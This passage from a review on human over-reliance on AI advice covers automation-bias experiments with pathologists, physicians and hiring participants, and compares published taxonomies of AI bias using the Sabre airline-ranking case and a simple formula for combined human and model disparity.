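*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following the advice was a sensible policy. A study that grades reliance by outcome can therefore report a high rate of over-reliance among people whose policy was sensible.

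When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A recruiter who first rates an applicant 60, sees an AI score of 80 and settles on 70 has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Whether that is too much weight depends on how accurate the recruiter's and the AI's estimates are, as in Gillis and colleagues' weighted average.

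Advice from language models is harder to score. A paragraph can be partly right, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, and advice about a career or a relationship may have no agreed right answer.

### Pathologists and a fallible detector

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary people doing unfamiliar tasks. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used novices. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested experts on a task from their own field. Its 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Each judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the set. The AI was a real detection program, highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the others.

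The researchers counted clear mistakes using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of the cut-off as the true value. Experts switched to the AI's side of the cut-off in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates. Of these switches, 29 were right and 38 were wrong.

The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, or 38 of all 560 assisted estimates. The share of correct first judgements that experts abandoned must be higher, as must the share of wrong AI advice that they accepted, because fewer than 560 first judgements were correct and fewer than 560 AI estimates were wrong. An earlier review found comparable automation bias rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

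Some of the 38 reversals may have had little to do with the AI. Everyone did the unaided round first, and no group repeated the task without help, so the experiment cannot separate the AI's influence from the ordinary variation in people's judgments when they see a difficult image twice.

The experts did better with the AI overall. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The harmful reversals occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without time pressure, but time pressure seemed to make them worse. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with time pressure and 19.4 without it.

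The researchers also estimated the weight of each source in the final number, at 0.44 for the AI's estimate and 0.55 for the expert's own earlier estimate. They describe this as anchoring, but a weight of 0.44 is not obviously excessive given that the AI improved average accuracy. More worryingly, the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although they moved less, so they could evidently recognise only some of the bad advice. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which protects against its errors but can also lead them to disregard its good advice.

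*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was right to 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced ones, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The radiologists were responding to a simulated system with a misleadingly good start, so these figures are weak evidence of error rates in ordinary practice.

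### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, examined whether people answer at all, whereas researchers studying reliance usually measure whether people's answers are right. In five experiments, 3,132 participants faced six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice couldn't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

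In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication with pre-recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The effect was just as strong in an experiment where the advice appeared automatically. Among participants in that experiment who earned nothing for accuracy, those without the advice declined 35% of the questions and those with it declined 1%.

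Across the experiments, participants who were not paid for accuracy were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it, so the advice must have led some people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have been right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants not paid for accuracy averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

These effects are large, but they may not show irrational behaviour. Someone who expects an assistant to be right three times in four has good reason to answer, and even a confidence of 75.9 is consistent with that belief. The belief was badly wrong here only because the researchers had made sure the advice was usually wrong. Nobody has yet tested whether willingness to say "I don't know" falls as far when the advice is usually right and answering would often be the better choice.

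Paying people for accuracy provided the best evidence that some of the errors were avoidable. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The payment raised accuracy by five to seven percentage points among those with AI, although the advice was the same. In two of the three experiments, it had no effect on people without AI. Participants offered the payment also asked for advice less often when they had the choice. They may have looked up some answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record, but that would still mean some of the errors were avoidable.

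### Physicians who did not learn from results

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether people over-rely on a new AI system at first and then correct themselves as they see how it performs. They ran two experiments, with 105 and 118 people who said they were physicians. Each participant saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether that patient had recovered.

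In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for both groups, raising the recovery rate from 20% to 70%. In the second, it had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | High sensitivity | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
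| Drug works | Low sensitivity | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless | High sensitivity | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug useless | Low sensitivity | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the false labels would have harmed patients. Treatment raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so leaving 44.3% of the 30 "low" patients untreated meant about 6.6 fewer recoveries per physician, compared with about 1.6 fewer among the 30 "high" patients.

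The labels also affected what the physicians could learn. A physician who treats 89% of the "high" patients sees only about three untreated ones, too few to judge how often such patients recover on their own. This may help explain why the physicians overrated the working drug for the "high" group and were almost exactly right about it for the "low" group, where they had seen many patients both with and without treatment.

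Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians' deference may have been reasonable. The disease was unfamiliar, nobody had told them whether the system was validated, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons are a better defense of the treatment decisions than of the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 results that contradicted the labels.

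It is also unclear how much the results depend on the labels coming from an AI. No comparison group received labels from another source, and the same team had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public who had not been told that the labels came from an AI. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their rating of this system's reliability predicted how strongly the labels affected their treatment decisions.

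### Reducing over-reliance

One common remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can accept a recommendation. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, and showing the AI's uncertainty among those that had no effect. This evidence comes mostly from novices. Deciding first may also lead people to cling to their own answer when the AI's advice is better.

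Researchers usually measure reliance by asking people to decide before seeing the AI's advice, so they can compare that answer with the final one. Twenty of the 22 studies did this. Many published figures therefore describe people who had already thought about the case, and reliance may be heavier in workplaces where people see the advice first.

Explanations are the most popular remedy for overreliance on AI, but they have a poor record. Researchers hoped that people who saw a system's reasons would notice when those reasons were bad. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes in its review of earlier work that explanations often made people more likely to follow a system's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

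Explanations can increase appropriate reliance on AI without making people better at spotting its errors. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of input. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations made people follow right and wrong advice more often, by about equal amounts. If most advice is right, following it more often is enough to raise appropriate reliance overall.

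Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it lets people check the AI's answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can see whether the path crosses a wall. If it predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists the factors that mattered most, the user still cannot check the prediction. In five of the experiments they collected, explanations allowed such checking, and each time people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. People with AI also did better than either alone in three other experiments, but there they used the AI's recommendations and confidence scores without any explanation.

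*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) agrees that explanations have seldom improved decisions but disputes this account of why. An explanation can carry useful information without proving the answer. For example, if an AI that screens reviews tends to highlight irrelevant words when it is wrong, an attentive user could learn to distrust its answer when it highlights such words. On this view, explanations should be judged by how much a good decision-maker could gain from them, which researchers can estimate before running an experiment.

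Incentives help a little. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, reminding people of the payment before every question raised the share of questions they declined from 2% to 8% with AI available, and from 32% to 41% without it. The payments were small, and larger stakes or a risk to reputation might have more effect.

Making people accountable has had mixed results. In a flight-simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that telling professional pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who themselves felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may make pilots more careful, or careful pilots may just be more likely to feel responsible. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, describes other flight simulations in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy reduced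 automation bias.

When Skitka and colleagues taught participants about automation bias and the errors it causes, the participants made fewer commission errors (following wrong advice) but no fewer omission errors (missing problems the system didn't flag). A warning to doubt the system's advice helps much less when the system shows nothing wrong, because users would have to keep checking everything themselves, and avoiding that work was usually the reason for buying the system.

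## How published classifications divide the sources of bias

Researchers and standards bodies have published many lists of the biases that affect AI systems, and they disagree about where automation bias belongs. Some group it with the reasoning errors that developers also make, some treat it as a problem of deployment, and some leave it out. The lists differ because they sort biases by different criteria, such as where a bias originates, when it enters or what kind of cause it has. Classifying one case under each list makes the differences easier to see.

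### Flights on the first screen

In the 1980s, travel agents in the United States booked flights through computerised reservation systems. American Airlines' Sabre and United Airlines' Apollo dominated the market, and other airlines complained to the US Justice Department that the two systems were biased. Friedman and Nissenbaum discuss the case in *Bias in Computer Systems*. The systems ranked the flights that met a customer's needs and placed journeys on a single airline higher. If a customer flew American from Phoenix to New York and needed a connection to London, American's flight to London would rank above British Airways', even though the customer had to change planes either way. The rule disadvantaged foreign airlines, which had few flights inside the United States, and US airlines that did not fly abroad.

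Each screen showed only two to five flights, and agents booked 90% of tickets from the first screen. The ranking determined which airlines appeared on that screen, and the agents' habit of booking from it made appearing there valuable.

The harm needed both a biased ranking and agents who favored the first screen, as an invented example shows. Suppose eight flights suit a customer equally well, four from the airline that owns the system and four from a rival, and each screen holds four. The ranking puts three of the owner's flights and one of the rival's on the first screen. If agents make 90% of their bookings from that screen, and choose evenly among the flights on each screen, the owner gets 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 70% of the bookings. The owner would get 50% if agents used both screens equally, or if a neutral ranking put two flights from each airline on each screen, however strongly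 agents preferred the first.

The 90% figure doesn't show that the agents were careless. The ranking also gave priority to nonstop flights and short journeys, so the best flight was probably often on the first screen, and looking further took time. An agent with no reason to suspect the ranking may have been sensible to stop there. In the notation used earlier, d = h(f(x), z), the ranking belongs to f and the agents' habit to h.

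### Sorting by when a bias arises

Friedman and Nissenbaum sort biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that exist independently of the system. A loan program has preexisting bias if it marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods because lenders already did so. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from the way designers solve a technical problem. Emergent bias arises only once people use the system, usually because society has changed or the users differ from those the designers expected. Friedman and Nissenbaum give the example of a cash machine with long written instructions, installed in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read.

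They count the reservation systems as a case of technical bias. The small screen could show only a few flights at a time, so the order was decisive, and it systematically favoured some airlines. If the owners chose the ordering rule to favour themselves, the bias also has a preexisting origin in their commercial interests.

The travel agents' habit is harder to place in Friedman and Nissenbaum's scheme. Of the three types, only emergent bias arises in use, but it requires a change or a mismatch, and busy travel agents were exactly the users the designers had in mind. The scheme is a useful reminder to designers that a system can become unfair after they finish it, even if nobody alters the code. But it has no obvious place for the predictable habits of intended users, and automation bias is often one of these.

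Suresh and Guttag sort sources of bias by the stage at which they arise. Six of their seven sources arise while developers build and test a model. The last, deployment bias, is a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and the way people use it. It often occurs when developers build and test a system as if it would act alone, although in practice a person interprets its output. Suresh and Guttag name automation bias and confirmation bias as two reasons a model that performs well in isolation may still cause harm.

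Suresh and Guttag's main example is criminal risk assessment tools. Developers design these tools to predict whether someone will commit a future crime, but courts have also used them to help decide the length of sentences. A high risk of reoffending may justify close supervision without justifying a longer prison sentence. They also cite a study of such tools in Kentucky, which found that evaluating the tools in isolation had created unrealistic expectations of their benefits.

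The first version of Suresh and Guttag's paper listed five sources of bias, all in the building and testing of a model. The second version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), added deployment bias as a sixth. The final version, from 2021, added learning bias as a seventh. The number of sources therefore partly reflects how finely Suresh and Guttag chose to divide the process at the time.

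The definition of deployment bias also changed. In the second version, deployment bias arose when people used or interpreted a system inappropriately, such as when a judge reads a risk score in an unexpected way. That wording suggests that the user is at fault. The final wording, about a mismatch, leaves open whether the judge misused the tool or the developers failed to consider how judges would use it.

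This scheme's great strength is that it helps identify a remedy, such as better labels rather than more data for the résumé scorer. But it covers building a system in much more detail than using one. Deployment bias includes a court that uses a risk score for the wrong purpose, a recruiter who accepts scores without thinking and another who accepts only the scores she agrees with, although these problems call for different remedies. Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that deployment bias is hard to fix because institutions and individual decision-makers determine h. They suggest models that people can interpret and interfaces that convey uncertainty, but explanations and displays of uncertainty did poorly in the experiments on reliance.

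The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has published a more detailed classification for civil servants. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) sorts biases into four groups by where they enter (world, data, design and ecosystem) and adds a fifth group for cognition. "Ecosystem" means the economic, legal and political setting in which organisations fund, build and buy AI. For most biases, the guide also marks the project stages where they matter most.

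Leslie and colleagues put automation bias under design rather than cognition. They use "design" to cover the whole life of a system, including its deployment, and they link automation bias to the stages of user training and system use and monitoring. In the main text, they discuss it under "system implementation" as one of the pitfalls of "bias-in-use".

The guide also has an entry for the opposite error, automation-distrust bias, which most of the other classifications lack. This bias occurs when users disregard useful advice because they are sceptical of AI or put too much faith in their own expertise. In one example, doctors rejected a system's early warnings of breast cancer because they could not see the cancer themselves. The entry is valuable for anyone who trains staff to use AI, because a course that warned only about over-reliance might make people too distrustful.

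Another of the guide's examples has the same structure as the airline case. A system helps family doctors screen for Alzheimer's disease by analysing patients' speech. Its developers trained it mainly on native English speakers from one region with a distinctive way of speaking, so it wrongly flags patients elsewhere. Doctors then defer to it even when a patient has done well on tests of memory, concentration and orientation. Leslie and colleagues present this as a case of automation bias, but it is equally one of unrepresentative data. More varied training recordings, or doctors who relied more on their own judgement, would have prevented many of the errors.

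### Sorting by what causes a bias

Schwartz and colleagues, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sort biases by cause. Systemic bias comes from institutional practices that advantage some social groups over others, even if everyone is following the rules. Statistical and computational bias comes from errors such as unrepresentative samples or oversimplified mathematics. Human bias comes from the way individuals and groups think.

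They chose this division because they believed that efforts to reduce AI bias concentrated too much on data and algorithms and overlooked people and institutions. An organisation that follows their scheme has to ask whether a hiring tool's training data were representative, and also who decided to buy the tool and whether the organisation needed one. The scheme is less helpful for identifying when a bias entered, because it classes both groupthink in a development team and over-reliance by a recruiter as human biases, although they occur at different times and in different organisations.

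The cause of a bias does not determine when it enters a system, because both human and statistical errors can occur during development or use. Human error can enter through the development team, or later through the recruiter. An unrepresentative sample distorts a model during development, but a sound model can also start to fail when people apply it to a setting it was not designed for. Schwartz and colleagues call this concept drift and list it as a statistical bias of "use and interpretation".

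NIST's classification has no separate entry for automation bias. The closest entry is automation complacency, which Schwartz and colleagues define as over-relying on automated systems or losing skills as a result, as people who depend on a spellchecker may do. The glossary also includes Mosier's definition of automation bias, almost word for word, under "annotator reporting bias" and "human reporting bias", where a reader would not expect it. The classification lists deployment bias among the biases of groups, though Schwartz and colleagues add that individuals are still the ones using the system.

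ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report by two international standards bodies, divides the sources of bias into human cognitive biases, data bias and bias from engineering decisions. It lists automation bias first among the human cognitive biases and defines it in the usual way.

In the ISO/IEC scheme, human cognitive bias can cause both data bias and engineering bias. A developer's assumptions may influence which records go into a dataset or which features the model uses. Some data bias has no such human cause, for example when a faulty sensor sends false readings. This chain of causes helps to trace a flaw in a finished model back to its source, but automation bias doesn't fit it well. A recruiter who trusts a score too much makes her error after the model has produced the score, and she hasn't changed the data or the engineering.

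ISO/IEC define confirmation bias as favouring an AI system's predictions when they confirm what one already believes. This makes it a form of use bias, close to selective adherence. But their main example is a developer who collects or labels data in ways that support existing beliefs, which is development bias. Both the user and the developer favour what they already believe, but retraining the model would help only with the bias the developer introduced.

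No newer edition seems to have replaced this report. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists the 2021 ISO/IEC text as current. Singapore Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026) has the same number, title and scope, and is probably a national adoption of the 2021 text.

### Sorting by what acts on what

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) lists 23 kinds of bias and places them on a loop that connects data, algorithm and user. Data shape the algorithm, the algorithm's output affects what users do, and users' behaviour becomes new data. The survey uses a loop because earlier groupings, such as "data" and "user interaction", ignored how these parts influence one another.

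Two of the biases in their list closely match the airline case. Presentation bias occurs because people can click only on what they see. Ranking bias occurs because people assume the top results are the most relevant and click on them more. Mehrabi and colleagues put both under user interaction bias, which they note can come from the interface as well as from the user. The loop could also have arisen in Sabre if it had learned from past bookings. Flights on the first screen would have sold better, and a later version might have ranked them highly because they were popular.

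The list is a good source of terms but a weak guide to how people weigh advice, because automation bias is not among its 23 kinds. It does include problems of research in general, such as funding bias, in which researchers report results that please their sponsors.

*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) criticises Mehrabi and colleagues for covering only data and models, which is a little unfair because users are one of the three parts of their loop. But the later survey adds two useful connections. Data can bias a user directly, as when an analyst mistakes a correlation for a cause, and one user can bias another by passing on distorted results. For example, a recruiter who writes "weak candidate" because of a faulty score may mislead a manager who never sees the score.

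### Where each scheme puts the airline case

The table shows where the two halves of the airline case belong in each classification. Friedman and Nissenbaum made the judgement about technical bias themselves, and the other placements follow from the published definitions.

| Classification | Sorts by | Automation bias | The ranking | The agents' habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Origin | No entry | Technical, perhaps also preexisting | No clear place |
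| Suresh and Guttag | Stage | Deployment bias | Measurement bias, loosely | Deployment bias |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Place in the loop | No entry | Algorithmic bias | Ranking and presentation bias |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Kind of cause | Human bias, under other names | Human bias (presentation) | Human bias (presentation and ranking) |
| ISO/IEC | Kind of cause | Human cognitive bias | Human cognitive bias (rule-based design) | Human cognitive bias (automation bias) |
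| Leslie and colleagues | Point of entry | Design | Design or ecosystem | Design (automation bias) |

Some of these placements fit poorly. Suresh and Guttag had learning systems in mind, whereas people wrote the rules for Sabre and Apollo. Measurement bias fits the ranking best, because the ranking used staying with one airline as a proxy for convenience, which was a bad proxy on journeys such as the one from Phoenix to London. NIST's systemic bias does not fit a rule that served the owners, because its definition concerns social groups, and airlines are not a social group.

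ISO/IEC put the design of rule-based systems under human cognitive bias because developers' experience and assumptions influence the rules they write. The agents' habit falls under the same heading. Changing the ranking once would have helped every airline it disadvantaged, whereas teaching agents to look at the second screen would have added time to every booking. Yet the heading alone could lead a reader to conclude that the airline case was a problem of human thinking and that training the agents was the answer. The heading also fits the ranking poorly if the owners favoured themselves on purpose, since that would have been a business strategy rather than an error of judgement.

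Of the six schemes, only the one by Leslie and colleagues draws much attention to who owned the two systems. Its ecosystem group includes unfair market dynamics, which applies here because two airlines controlled the screens their competitors had to sell through. An auditor who examined only the code might not have asked why airlines ran the systems instead of a neutral company.

Suresh and Guttag's scheme is probably the best starting point for a developer who wants to repair a model, because it separates faults that need different repairs. It also separates the ranking from the agents' habit more clearly than most of the other schemes do. NIST's scheme is better for reviewing a whole organisation, and the one by Leslie and colleagues is better for preparing staff to use a system. None of these schemes estimates how much each source contributed to a particular harm. In the invented example,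 the owner's extra 20 percentage points of bookings disappeared when either the ranking or the habit changed, so dividing the points between the two would be arbitrary.

### How firmly the authors draw their lines

Suresh and Guttag state that their categories are not mutually exclusive, but argue that treating each one as distinct makes it less confusing and easier to tackle. In the second version, they explained that a single application could suffer from any combination of the biases. The categories can still be sharp, because distinct biases can occur together. In their scheme, the airline case combines a fault in the ranking with another in the way agents used it.

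Overlap is more serious when a single fault belongs to two categories. The ISO/IEC report classifies societal bias as a human cognitive bias but adds that it can also count as data bias. Its example is the use of arrest records to predict which prisoners will reoffend after release. The flawed records are both evidence of prejudice in society and a defect in the dataset.

Leslie and colleagues' categories overlap similarly in how they describe users. They put confirmation bias under cognition, and their example is a professional who trusts common sense and experience and dismisses an AI system's recommendations, however sound. Much the same behavior fits their definition of automation-distrust bias, which they put under design.

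Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge the overlap most openly. They call their definitions "intertwined" and say they placed each one on the part of the loop where they thought it had the most effect. The overlap also occurs within one entry of NIST's glossary, where Schwartz and colleagues define presentation bias as arising from how an interface shows or ranks information, or from users' own biased interaction with it. This definition covers both the ranking in Sabre and the agents who booked from its first screen, so someone told only that the case was "presentation bias" would not know which of the two to change.

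## When a person decides with biased advice

As in the airline case, many decisions made with AI combine a flaw in the advice with the biases of the person who acts on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* calls this interplay compound human-AI bias. The two biases can add up or cancel out.

### A formula for shared decisions

Suppose a recruiter follows a tool's recommendation with probability r and otherwise decides as she would have done without it. Deciding alone, she would invite a share P of the applicants in some group, while the tool recommends a share M of them. The share she ends up inviting is

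(1 − r) × P + r × M

If r is the same for two groups, subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

final disparity = (1 − r) × person's own disparity + r × model's disparity

The table shows three invented cases. The first two are about invitations to interview, and the third is about a benefits office deciding whom to investigate for fraud.

| Case | Person alone, A / B | Model, A / B | Reliance, A / B | Result, A / B | Disparity |
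|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed person, biased model | 50% / 50% | 60% / 40% | 0.8 / 0.8 | 58% / 42% | 16 points |
| Biased person, fairer model | 55% / 45% | 51% / 49% | 0.8 / 0.8 | 51.8% / 48.2% | 3.6 points |
| Reliance differs by group | 0% / 0% | 40% / 40% | 0.5 / 0.8 | 20% / 32% | 12 points |

The even-handed recruiter decides a fifth of the cases herself, so she removes only a fifth of the model's 20-point disparity. The biased recruiter's own disparity is 10 points, but it falls to 3.6 because she mostly follows a model that is fairer than she is. If she followed it only half the time, the disparity would be 6 points. Telling her to trust the model less would therefore make her decisions less fair, even though the model is slightly biased.

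At the benefits office, the model flags 40% of each group, and the official investigates only people it has flagged. He acts on half the flags in group A and 80% of those in group B, so he investigates people in group B 60% more often. An audit of the model would find no disparity, and his decisions show none when he works without it.

When reliance, r, is the same for both groups, the final disparity always lies between the person's and the model's. If the final disparity is larger than both, either reliance differs between groups or the advice has changed how the person judges on her own.

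Biases in opposite directions can cancel out. If a recruiter favours men by 10 points and a tool favours women by 20, the disparity disappears when she follows the tool a third of the time. If she follows it more often, her decisions favour women.

### Even-handed people and a biased recommender

A 2025 University of Washington-led experiment comes close to the case of an even-handed person advised by a biased model. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people in the United States choose applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two applicants were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similarly good work histories. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked him.

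Participants did the first round alone and then saw recommendations constructed by the researchers. Neutral recommendations favoured one applicant from each group. Severely biased ones favoured both applicants from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased ones either followed the racial preferences that the researchers had measured in three language models or reversed them.

Anyone who picks three of the four qualified applicants must take two from one group and one from the other, so Wilson and colleagues measured how often two of the three were White. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

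| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderately pro-White | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severely pro-White | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderately pro-minority | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severely pro-minority | 0% | 9.3% |

The formula closely fits the results for the two severe conditions. With a reliance of 0.81, it predicts that participants would favour White applicants 90.4% of the time when the AI favoured White applicants and 9.4% when it favoured minority applicants. With moderate bias, participants' choices matched the AI's rates so closely that the implied reliance is about 1. For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper or usher, severe bias implies a reliance of 0.67 when the AI favoured minority applicants and 0.74 when it favoured White ones.

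The 90% figure is easy to misread because it counts majorities rather than people. When the AI was severely pro-White, participants picked about 95% of the White applicants for high-status jobs and 55% of the others, a disparity of 40 percentage points. Without AI, the disparity was less than one point. The largest possible disparity was 50 points, since even a participant who followed every recommendation had to add one minority applicant to reach the required three.

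People may have relied less on the severely biased AI because some of them noticed the pattern. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an earlier experiment with German and Turkish applicants, found that people who noticed a bias followed the recommendations less. But in the newer study, severe pro-minority bias influenced even participants who called the recommendations poor. They chose a majority of White candidates for high-status jobs 44.6 percentage points less often, compared with no AI.

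Participants who called the recommendations unimportant resisted some biases better than others. Severe bias that matched common stereotypes, favouring White applicants for high-status jobs and minority applicants for low-status ones, moved their choices by only 4 points on average, compared with 49.3 points for equally severe bias in the other direction. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people find familiar kinds of bias easier to spot. The analysis was exploratory, so the finding is tentative and needs further research.

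The experiment is strong evidence that biased advice can create a disparity among people who show none on their own, but weaker evidence of how large that disparity would be in a real company. Participants were choosing among equally good applicants, so they had little reason to overrule the AI. A recruiter might resist more if the tool recommended somebody visibly worse. Most participants also had little or no experience of hiring.

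### People with stereotypes of their own

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) studied people who were biased before they saw any advice. In four online experiments, 782 participants looked at photographs of young White men and women and chose traits that fitted their first impression of each person. Earlier raters had scored each trait for how strongly people associate it with men or with women. The experiments measured each participant's stereotyping as the difference between the average scores of the traits they chose for men and for women.

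Participants judged 24 faces on their own and then 24 new ones with help they believed came from an AI. In two of the experiments, the help was a set of highlighted traits. In the other two, it was a short description that GPT-3.5 wrote around three traits. The researchers chose the traits to reinforce stereotypes, to challenge them or, in some conditions, to be neutral.

Every group stereotyped when working alone. Advice that reinforced the stereotypes made participants stereotype more, while advice that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern, so that participants assigned the more stereotypically feminine traits to men. The formula predicts both results, as long as the advice is more extreme than the participants and they give it enough weight.

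Allan and colleagues also conclude that challenging advice influenced participants less than reinforcing advice did. In the second experiment, participants who received reinforcing advice ended up with 46% as much stereotyping as the advice contained, while those who received challenging advice ended up with 29% as much reverse stereotyping. But this difference could arise even if both groups relied on the advice equally. Someone who already holds a stereotype starts closer to reinforcing advice, and challenging advice must offset that stereotype before it can produce any reverse stereotyping. For example, the formula gives 46% and 29% if both groups gave the advice a weight of 0.375 and their own stereotyping was about 14% as strong as the advice's.

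How often participants chose the recommended traits is better evidence of reluctance. When describing men, they accepted advice that challenged stereotypes less often than advice that reinforced them, but when describing women, they accepted both about equally. Participants would have chosen some of the reinforcing traits without the advice, which inflates agreement with it, but this presumably applied to descriptions of women as well. Participants therefore seem to have been less willing to describe men in stereotypically feminine terms than to describe women in stereotypically masculine ones.

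The neutral descriptions are the closest test of whether fairer advice corrects a biased person. In the third experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any stereotyping when participants received these descriptions. In the fourth, participants stereotyped about as much as before. The main change was that GPT-3.5 no longer had to use the chosen traits word for word, and its neutral descriptions contained an average of 1.71 of the three traits, down from 2.32. Participants had to pick traits from a fixed list, so the looser descriptions may have given them less guidance about which to choose and therefore done less to correct their bias.

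*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* studied base-rate neglect, a bias in reasoning rather than a social stereotype. It is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. For example, suppose 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, though even doctors often guess a much higher figure. The percentage is low because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer, so most positive results are false alarms.

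In the experiment, 46 people in the UK diagnosed invented patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on symptoms that all three diseases can cause. The instructions made clear that colds are extremely common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. Each participant used two AI tools and judged 60 patients with each, once before seeing the tool's advice and once after. One tool's training data had equal numbers of cases of the three diseases. About 90% of the other tool's training cases were dengue, an imbalance that might arise from collecting data during an outbreak.

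The balanced tool's advice lowered the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold by about 21%, while the unbalanced tool's advice raised them by about 58%. Yet participants followed the unbalanced tool much less often. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched in 55% of cases with the balanced tool but only 12% with the unbalanced one. Many apparently noticed that the unbalanced tool recommended dengue too often, and then rejected its correct advice as well as its wrong advice.

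The formula treats reliance as fixed, but in this study reliance fell sharply when the tool was biased. This protected people somewhat, but the tool still influenced them. The researchers had selected the patients so that each tool was right exactly half the time. On ordinary test cases, the balanced tool was right 82% of the time and the unbalanced one 73%. People might take longer to stop relying on a biased tool that was right more often.

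It is less clear that the unbalanced tool amplified a bias that people already had. Before seeing advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, so they were already taking its rarity into account to some extent. Their main difficulty was telling colds from influenza. For dengue, the biased tool seems more likely to have created an error than to have reinforced an existing bias, although participants' answers before seeing advice drifted towards dengue as they kept using the tool.

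### Following advice more readily for some groups

The benefits official in the table shows selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits what one already believes, for example about a social group. If the model flags a share m of both groups, and the person alone would flag a share p of both, the disparity that selective adherence creates is

(reliance for B − reliance for A) × (m − p)

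For the official, this is 0.3 × 40%, or 12 percentage points. If he would have investigated 30% of each group without the model, it would be 3 points. Selective adherence therefore matters most when the advice differs a lot from what the person would have done without it.

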